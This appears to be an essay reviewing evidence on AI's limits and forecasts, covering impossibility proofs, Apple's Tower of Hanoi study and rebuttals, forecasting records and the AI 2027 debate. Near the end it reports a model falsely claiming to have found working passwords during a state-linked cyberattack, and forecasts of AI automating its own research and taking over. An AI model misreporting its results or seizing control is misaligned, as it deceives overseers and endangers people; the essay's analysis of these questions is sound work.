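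So the theorem gives little support to the claim that language models cannot reason. It concerns inputs of unlimited length and does not predict the length at which a particular model with dozens of layers will fail. It also does not cover chains of thought, which current models use for most hard problems. It is useful in practice because it explains why writing out steps helps so much.

The positive theorems also have a gap, because they prove that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) partly closes this gap by proving that training can produce the right step-by-step method for some artificial tasks, including on problems longer than those in training. Theorists have since turned to finer questions, such as when a transformer can succeed without its chain of thought (*Ceiling of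 a Task*, 2026) and how efficiently the steps can carry out an algorithm (*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, 2026).

### A proof against learning human behaviour

In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues set out to prove a much more ambitious theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that nobody can create human-like intelligence by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They concluded that AI systems built in the near future would be "at best decoys", which look like minds but are not.

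They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source $D$ that pairs situations with human behaviour. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves suitably a little more often than chance:

$$p \ge \frac{k}{m} + \epsilon$$

In this formula, $p$ is the probability that the program's behaviour suits a situation drawn from $D$, $m$ is the number of possible behaviours, and $k$ is the number that suit the situation. If 2 behaviours out of 100 are suitable, guessing succeeds 2% of the time, and the program has to beat 2% by a margin $\epsilon$. The margin may be tiny, as long as it does not shrink too fast as situations get more complicated. Dr. Ingenia needs only a modest chance of finding such a program.

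The theorem is that no efficient method can do even this. The proof uses a puzzle in which you are given a set of yes-or-no answers and must find out which of two cases holds. Either a short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved that this kind of puzzle is among those that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method, she could run it on the data and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program did noticeably better than a coin toss, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second would. An efficient method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, so if computer scientists are right that this is impossible, no such method exists.

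### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the flaw is a change in what $D$ stands for. At first $D$ is a source of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any source that a fast program could generate, including sources that have nothing to do with people. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn from every such source, but leaves open whether one can learn from people.

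The difference matters because human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people playing chess mostly make legal moves, which rules out a vast number of imaginable sources of their behaviour. A source that scrambles its answers with a secure code may be impossible to learn, but van Rooij and colleagues did not show that human behaviour comes from such a source.

Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would apply equally to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct label", the conclusion is that no efficient method can learn to classify the photographs, although a network did so in 2012. It would also follow that no efficient method can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, or to predict people's next words noticeably better than chance, which even GPT-2 did.

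A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. It would also have to allow for designs that suit a particular kind of data, as convolutional networks suit images. And it could not rely on a few unlearnable examples. Nobody can learn to predict the result of encrypting messages with a secret random key, for instance, but this is not an interesting limit on AI. Guerzhoy adds that the learning problem may become easier if the data include a person's written working.

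His reply refutes the published proof. It does not show that learning from data will produce a human-like mind, and he does not claim that it does. Somebody might still find a good reason why human behaviour is too hard to learn, but it would have to involve facts about people.

### An impossibility argument from 2026

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture. They think a machine would have to cope with surroundings that keep changing in ways that past averages do not reveal, and that nobody will ever build the models this requires.

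One standard reply to these proofs is that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. This reply is weak because it guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and there might never be enough data to find them. A better reply is that people also cope with a changing world without a complete model of it, so it is unclear why a machine would need one. The premise that a machine does need one is a claim about intelligence, which mathematics alone cannot establish.

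Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss AI's rising test scores, partly because the answers may have leaked into the training data and partly because developers aim at the tests. This is a fair complaint about many benchmarks, but it does not apply to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced six weeks later, since there was no known answer to leak. Writing a proof in Lean is still very different from getting by in an unpredictable world, so Landgrebe and Smith's main argument does not depend on whether AI can do it.

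## The "Illusion of Thinking" study and what a failed test shows

Most claims about what AI cannot do rest on a test that some model failed, and a failed test is harder to interpret than a theorem. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much-discussed paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, suffer a collapse in accuracy on puzzles beyond a certain size.

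### Four puzzles that can grow

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because they could make a puzzle bigger without changing its rules, and because they worried that models had already been trained on the questions in standard mathematics tests.

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
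- **Checker Jumping:** swap the red and blue checkers in a row that has one empty space.
- **River Crossing:** take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

The researchers mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, comparing reasoning versions with ordinary ones. For some tests they added OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

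On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones both scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude's reasoning version was almost perfect with five discs, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method made almost no difference.

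Shojaee and colleagues concluded that "current approaches may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Their measurements support a narrower claim, limited to a few models that had to write out every move correctly without tools.

### Did the models run out of room?

To move $N$ discs, you move the smaller $N-1$ out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum is $2^N-1$. The table uses an estimate of 10 tokens per move.

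| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Share of the 64,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could write out the 15-disc solution within the limit, so we can't infer anything about their reasoning from failures at that size. Shojaee and colleagues later removed all sizes above 12 discs.

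The estimate of 10 tokens comes from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors. Many people took it seriously, though, and some of its points are right. A corrected version concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, but suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

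That may explain some failures, but probably not most of them. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255, too early for lack of room to be the cause. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, repeated the test with up to eight discs and found the same collapse, although no answer was cut off. But they ran each test only once, and a single run can mislead, as it did with the 2018 past tense network.

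Another of Apple's results is harder to explain by length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs before its first mistake, but fewer than 50 with 12. Yet the shortest solutions to the two puzzles begin with the same 1,023 moves. To get 12 discs to the third peg, you first move 11 to the second peg, and to do that you first move 10 to the third peg, which is the whole 10-disc puzzle. So the model made mistakes with 12 discs on moves it could get right with 10. This is good evidence that it did not apply one method consistently.

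### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's best point is that the study counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles that were impossible to solve. In Apple's larger puzzles, the boat held three people, and no solution exists with six or more pairs of actors and agents. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible sizes but replied that most of their models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings.

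Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only puzzles that have solutions. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, which the models in Apple's study had failed to solve. It also solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat that holds four makes the puzzle simple. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, so every actor stays with their agent. Repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. The size of a puzzle is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty, and a model can correctly list nearly 200 moves if the pattern is simple.

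### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. A model that can write the program presumably has the method in some form but has trouble carrying out thousands of steps one by one.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. They compared their test to a mathematics exam that makes students integrate by hand, even though software could do it. The comparison is reasonable, but it also weakens their case. A teacher who wanted to know whether a student understood the Tower of Hanoi would ask for the method and a short example, and would not fail the student for one slip in 255 moves.

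### Failed reasoning or accumulated errors?

If a model has a small chance of error at every move, long answers will usually fail even if its method is sound. With a 1% chance of error per move, it would complete 255 moves without a mistake only about 8% of the time.

Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the researchers made a DeepSeek model always choose the most probable one. Its accuracy still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. This shows that random choice did not cause the collapse, though small errors in the model's internal calculations still could have.

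Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, think it does. They asked three models for the first moves of a 10-disc puzzle, with the discs relabelled so that a memorised solution would not help. They also supplied a method that requires almost no thought. The model writes the number of the move in binary, and the position of the last 1 shows which disc to move. Move 6 is 110, so the second-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed on long lists of moves.

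They explain the collapse by small errors in how the model weighs earlier tokens. These errors build up until they push it to a wrong token. In one simple case of their formula, the chance of a perfect answer with $c$ moves is

$$a = 1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $r$ measures the noise. If $r$ is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400. A graph of these figures looks as if the model suddenly lost the ability to reason, but the noise rate never changed.

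The formula fitted most of their tests, including list reversal and multiplication. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once they told the model exactly which method to use. The good fit shows that a sudden collapse is weak evidence that a model has reached the limit of its understanding. It does not prove their explanation, because other causes could produce a similar curve. The theorems about transformers that answer immediately do not explain the collapse, since the models tested here write out their steps.

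If accumulated errors are the trouble, correcting them along the way should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that asks a language model for one Hanoi move at a time and shows it only what it needs for that move. The system asks repeatedly until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the vote picks the right move with probability

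$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

With $p$ at 0.99 and $k$ at 4, the chance of getting more than a million moves right in a row is about 99%. The system solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error, and it did not need a reasoning model.

Breaking up the task does not help much without a way to correct mistakes. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, and it still failed consistently at around eight discs. Su and colleagues let models move one disc at a time and see the result, but the models often got stuck in loops and did worse than before.

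Voting also fails if a model keeps making the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave several models the strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for single moves. With 15 checkers of each colour, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got most moves right nearly every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. Taking more votes only makes such an error more likely to win. When the researchers had models predict eight moves ahead and compared overlapping predictions, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour in 80% of runs. That puzzle takes 323 moves, whereas Apple had reported collapse at 24 moves.

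Pushkin and Abbé combined many answers from the model, so this was not a rerun of Apple's test, but it shows that the point of collapse depends on the model and the procedure. Planning in general has also improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems from the latest International Planning Competition, while the specialised planning programs that won the competition solved 234.

Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" found a real weakness in the reasoning models of early 2025, which could not reliably carry out long procedures by themselves, even when they had the instructions. Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on whether reasoning includes careful execution. The study is not evidence of a general limit on language models, much less on neural networks.

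### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists commonly describe this problem by distinguishing competence, which is what a system is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965, and in 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should respect it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate it with one student who cheats and passes without knowing the subject and another who knows it but fails because of anxiety.

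Millière and Rathkopf say that when psychologists apply the distinction to people, they consider both that a success may not show ability and that a failure may not show a lack of it. With language models, they say, researchers readily doubt the successes but seldom the failures. Fodor and Pylyshyn made allowances for people who get lost in complicated sentences, and researchers should do the same for a model that loses track of 255 moves.

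Millière and Rathkopf describe two biases in how people judge models. "Auxiliary oversight" means overlooking that a failure was caused by something unrelated to the ability being tested, such as the format of the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from tests of whether a model can tell that somebody holds a false belief. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may fail to answer in the required format but still give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing a model's method because people don't use it.

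A defender could abuse the distinction by blaming every failure on performance. The way to check is to remove the supposed obstacle and test again. In the Apple case, allowing longer answers would not have fixed the eight-disc failures, so length is a poor explanation for them. Error correction did fix much longer answers, which supports the view that the models had trouble with execution.

### People under the same conditions

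Apple's researchers did not test people on the puzzles. Gary Marcus's Guardian column about the study had the headline "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". But his article *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, admits that many people fail with eight discs, though it also backs the study.

A fair comparison would have people type all 255 moves as rows of numbers, with no discs to handle and no credit for an answer with any mistake. They could use scratch paper, because the models could write notes. People and models should also get the same instructions and practice. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that people often get practice trials and attention checks, while models get the question with no preparation.

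Even then, the human score would not be a fixed standard. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how well people solve a set of visual puzzles used to test AI, warns that its averages depend on pay, time pressure and who takes part. It separates the average score from whether anyone can solve a given puzzle. A critic who compares a model's average with the best that any person can do is comparing the model's performance with human competence.

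The human score is essential to the explanatory claim that models don't reason as people do. For someone deciding whether to trust a model with a long procedure, an ordinary computer program is a better comparison, because it keeps track of which step it is on.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

The opposite error is to take a success as proof of an ability. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to tiny, unintended movements by its questioners. He removed this suspected shortcut by using questioners who did not know the answer, and the horse then usually got it wrong. A researcher can similarly test an excuse for failure by removing the suspected obstacle.

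A test's questions and answers may also be in a language model's training data, which gives the model another shortcut. Researchers call this contamination. Shojaee and colleagues found signs of it in the AIME, an American mathematics exam. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, but the models did worse on it. One explanation is that the models had memorised some of the 2024 answers, which had been public for longer. The researchers were right to leave the question open, because an exam that is easier for people can still be harder for models.

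Contamination also weakens the best evidence in the models' defence. The short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could reproduce it without working anything out. A better test would be to change the puzzle's rules so that no published program solves it, then ask the model to write one that does.

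## Forecasts of rapid or dangerous progress

Enthusiasts have predicted that machines would soon match people for as long as sceptics have said they could not. The enthusiasts' forecasts are often easier to check than the sceptics' claims because many have a deadline. But a machine may be able to do a job years before anyone relies on it, so it helps to judge forecasts of capability separately from forecasts of use.

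### Famous deadlines

| Forecast | Deadline | What machines could do by then | What people used by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US Navy's perceptron, 1958: a computer that will "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence" | About 1959 for reading and writing, no date for the rest | Tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right | Nothing |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957: "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Play like a weak club player | Nothing |
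| Simon, 1965: machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a man can do | 1985 | Play strong chess and give expert advice in a few narrow fields | Factory robots and some advice programs |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Match specialists on some kinds of scan, in studies | Software that assisted radiologists in some hospitals |
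| Elon Musk, April 2024: AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Reach gold-medal scores in school mathematics contests, but still invent facts | Chatbots and coding assistants, very widely |
| Musk, August 2026: AI able to do "anything digital" at "a superhuman level by the end of next year" | End of 2027 | Open | Open |

The first quotation comes from a New York Times report on a press demonstration of Rosenblatt's Navy-funded work. Reporters watched a two-million-dollar IBM computer learn to sort the cards after fifty attempts. According to the article, Rosenblatt said that conscious machines that could reproduce themselves were possible in principle. The article's opening sentence presented this possibility as something the Navy expected. The Navy also predicted, without a date, that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their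 names and translate speech instantly. More than half a century later, ordinary phones can do all of this.

Simon and Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, were wrong by thirty years about when a computer would succeed at chess. Deep Blue won in 1997 with fast search and hand-written chess knowledge, so symbolic AI eventually did what they had promised. They also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. A program settled a sixty-year-old question in algebra in 1996, though calling that result important overstates it. The proofs of 2026 certainly qualify, but they came almost sixty years after the deadline.

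Simon's 1965 forecast was about what machines would be able to do. He expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, even if machines could do them. The forecast was still wrong, because no machine in 1985 could do most office or manual work at any price.

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also said that "people should stop training radiologists now." This advice was worse than the forecast. Networks did match specialists at particular tasks, such as finding breast cancer in mammograms. But reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and a program that works well in one hospital may do worse in another. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. That year, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

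Musk's 2027 forecast differs from his 2025 one in more than the date, though Marcus treats them as the same claim pushed back. In the new one, Musk leaves out physical work but predicts superhuman performance at everything else, so a single digital task that people still do better would refute it. Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026) reports it as a forecast about "nearly all" digital work, which would be much easier to fulfil. Anyone who scores the forecast in 2028 should use Musk's own words.

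Famous failed predictions are a biased sample because people enjoy repeating them. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected a larger sample of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and recent predictions were much like old ones that had already failed. If people say "in about twenty years" in every decade, their predictions are weak evidence about the technology. The next such prediction could still be right, since a forecaster who always says twenty years will be right eventually.

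### Forecasters who expected too little

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems. Participants give probabilities on questions with fixed terms, and the organisers check all the answers, including the dull ones. Participants have mostly underestimated AI progress, especially in mathematics.

| Milestone | Who made the forecast | Expected date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half the problems right on MATH | Paid forecasters, 2021 | Mid-2025 | June 2022 |
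| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | AI experts, 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 |
| A famous unsolved problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. When the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the first forecasts in 2021, the best system solved 6.9% of the problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. The errors were smaller a year later, when the result was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of the range Steinhardt had predicted (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Metaculus forecasters did about as well as he did, and AI experts did better than superforecasters, who have excellent records of forecasting world events. *Artificial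 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that both experts and superforecasters "systematically underestimated" such progress. That describes the first year better than the second, when some forecasters had learned from their earlier errors.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is harder, with six problems for the world's best school students. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts gave AI only an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal performance by July 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups underestimated AI here but overestimated carbon removal, expecting machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did.

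Two people known for worrying about AI disagreed about the same medal. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano recorded an 8% chance of gold by 2025, against at least 16% for Yudkowsky. The size of the numbers determines how much the outcome can reveal. A gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view:

$$\frac{0.16}{0.08}=2 \qquad\qquad \frac{1-0.08}{1-0.16}\approx 1.1$$

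By this arithmetic, somebody who trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if there is a gold medal, but should trust Christiano only 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if there isn't. Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so a smaller change would be reasonable.

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Google's model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit and scored 35 out of 42. Yudkowsky won the bet, although he too had thought failure was more likely. The model did not solve the last problem, and Christiano had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest one.

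The largest miss in the table comes from a survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, cited in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Less than two years before OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, their median date for solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

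Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. This is a loose summary of many statements, and Musk's 2024 forecast doesn't fit it. Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output.

People who expected rapid progress predicted AI's test results fairly well but its effects less well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

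| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

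They underestimated how much customers would pay and overestimated how much the public would worry. Accurate forecasts of test scores are therefore weak evidence that the same person's forecasts about society will be accurate. Similarly, in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions settled so far had almost no relation to how likely they thought a catastrophe was this century, so the superforecasters' poor forecasts about mathematics are no reason to adopt the experts' views on extinction.

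### Were the warnings right?

Claims of danger can also be checked if they are specific about what will go wrong and with which systems. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

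Withholding the model could explain only some of that, because two graduate students had published their own copy in August. The fears were exaggerated for GPT-2, but they described later models much better. In 2024, OpenAI reported stopping five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its newer systems. By 2025, the rating company NewsGuard had counted more than 1,200 news sites that published AI-written text with little human oversight. OpenAI had warned of these kinds of misuse at least five years before these reports. Even then, the harm was smaller than many people had feared, since none of the five campaigns seemed to have gained much of an audience by using AI.

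A more serious warning is that AI will help people without training to make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), tested part of this claim with a randomised trial. In a real laboratory, the researchers gave 153 novices tasks modelled on the skills needed to produce a virus. Some could use mid-2025 language models and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

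The result counts against the claim that those models could turn a typical beginner into a competent virologist. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help. Only about nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect, and the group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 (a small hindrance) to 2.6 (a large benefit). The trial also doesn't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do, how much more a practiced user could get out of them, or how much they would help someone who already has laboratory training.

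The 421 forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and similar risks to "high" in 2025, and it did. Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated how much help models could give to non-experts. But OpenAI first raised the rating as a precaution and said that it had no definitive evidence of such help, so the forecasters may have been more accurate about the help than about the rating.

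A forecast about hacking has fared better. In 2018, Miles Brundage, who later bet against Marcus, and 25 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They predicted that AI would automate the laborious parts of a cyberattack, so that attackers would no longer have to choose between attacking many targets and attacking them well. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only a handful of decisions in each campaign.

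This case is close to what Brundage and colleagues described, though it came a little late, since they were considering technology they thought plausible within five years. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few details for them to check its account. The attack also showed a limit of the model, which sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

### Automated research in 2027?

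The most closely watched forecast of danger is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over improving AI during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, AI then kills nearly everyone. The scenario includes many intermediate predictions, so readers can check its accuracy before the period it covers is over.

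In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of its pace. They later raised this to about 75%. The February figure was already 75% when they averaged individual predictions instead of categories of prediction. Revenue was ahead of the scenario. According to Todd, the scenario had the leading AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning at about $65 billion.

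The group's dates have moved back and forth. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported in August that the group's dates had hardly changed, but less than three months later they changed a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The term means a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028.

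Their main evidence is a report by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an index that combines many tests, and since October 2025 they have gained about 29 a year. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any speed-up, to 2.9.

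METR then guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which matches a simple calculation:

$$1+0.8\times(1.9-1)=1.72$$

The 1.9 figure is a measurement with a wide margin of error, but the 0.8 figure is a judgement that METR itself called very uncertain. Outsiders also cannot check all of the reasoning behind the judgement. METR says that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the speed-up, but it left the evidence out of the public version of its report.

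The result also surprised the forecasters. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. They kept the model, selected the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, and got a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. A model that has just failed so badly is a poor basis for a precise date, and they admit they don't yet know why it failed. Their simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, which are better evidence that the superhuman researcher will arrive soon than that it will arrive in any particular month.

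Other people moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, who had given the Olympiad medal an 8% chance, now thinks AI could potentially take over within six to twelve months and wants companies to pause. "Could potentially" gives no probability, so a 2027 without a takeover would neither confirm nor refute the claim.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at that may still lack the data it needs to master other fields. This is a strong objection to the forecast about top experts, but it doesn't apply to the one about AI researchers.

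He also offers other explanations for the speed-up, including that Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. He cites a model in which doubling that computing power relative to the trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast. He distrusts an informal poll in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. By his calculation, even a sevenfold gain would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up, the typical answer was 40% of their colleagues, which implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast. That would make overall progress at most 1.12 times as fast.

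OpenAI's question compared its newest models with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, so the answer understates the benefit over having no AI, though the comparison is close to the right one for a speed-up that began in October 2025. But if the two effects multiply, Tadepalli's figures give 1.24 × 1.12, or about 1.4, which is below METR's 95% interval. He thinks the true benefit of AI was somewhat higher than the survey implies, and his explanation requires it to be. His figures suggest that METR's 80% is too high, but they don't account for the whole speed-up.

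Tadepalli's other evidence is that Google DeepMind recently caught up with its rivals in public tests, although its research seems less automated than Anthropic's. If automation were decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He concedes that the companies' unreleased models may still be far apart.

The end of 2027 may not settle the dispute. Somebody who gives a 35% chance that AI will surpass top experts by then agrees with Tadepalli that it probably won't, so the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher is the clearer test. That forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows progress by a substantial amount, and this condition is already in doubt. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists reports from the end of November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement, and that OpenAI had called for a slower pace without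 making specific commitments. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, people will have to decide whether such delays were large enough to excuse the forecast's failure. Lifland and colleagues could make that easier by saying now what would count as substantial.
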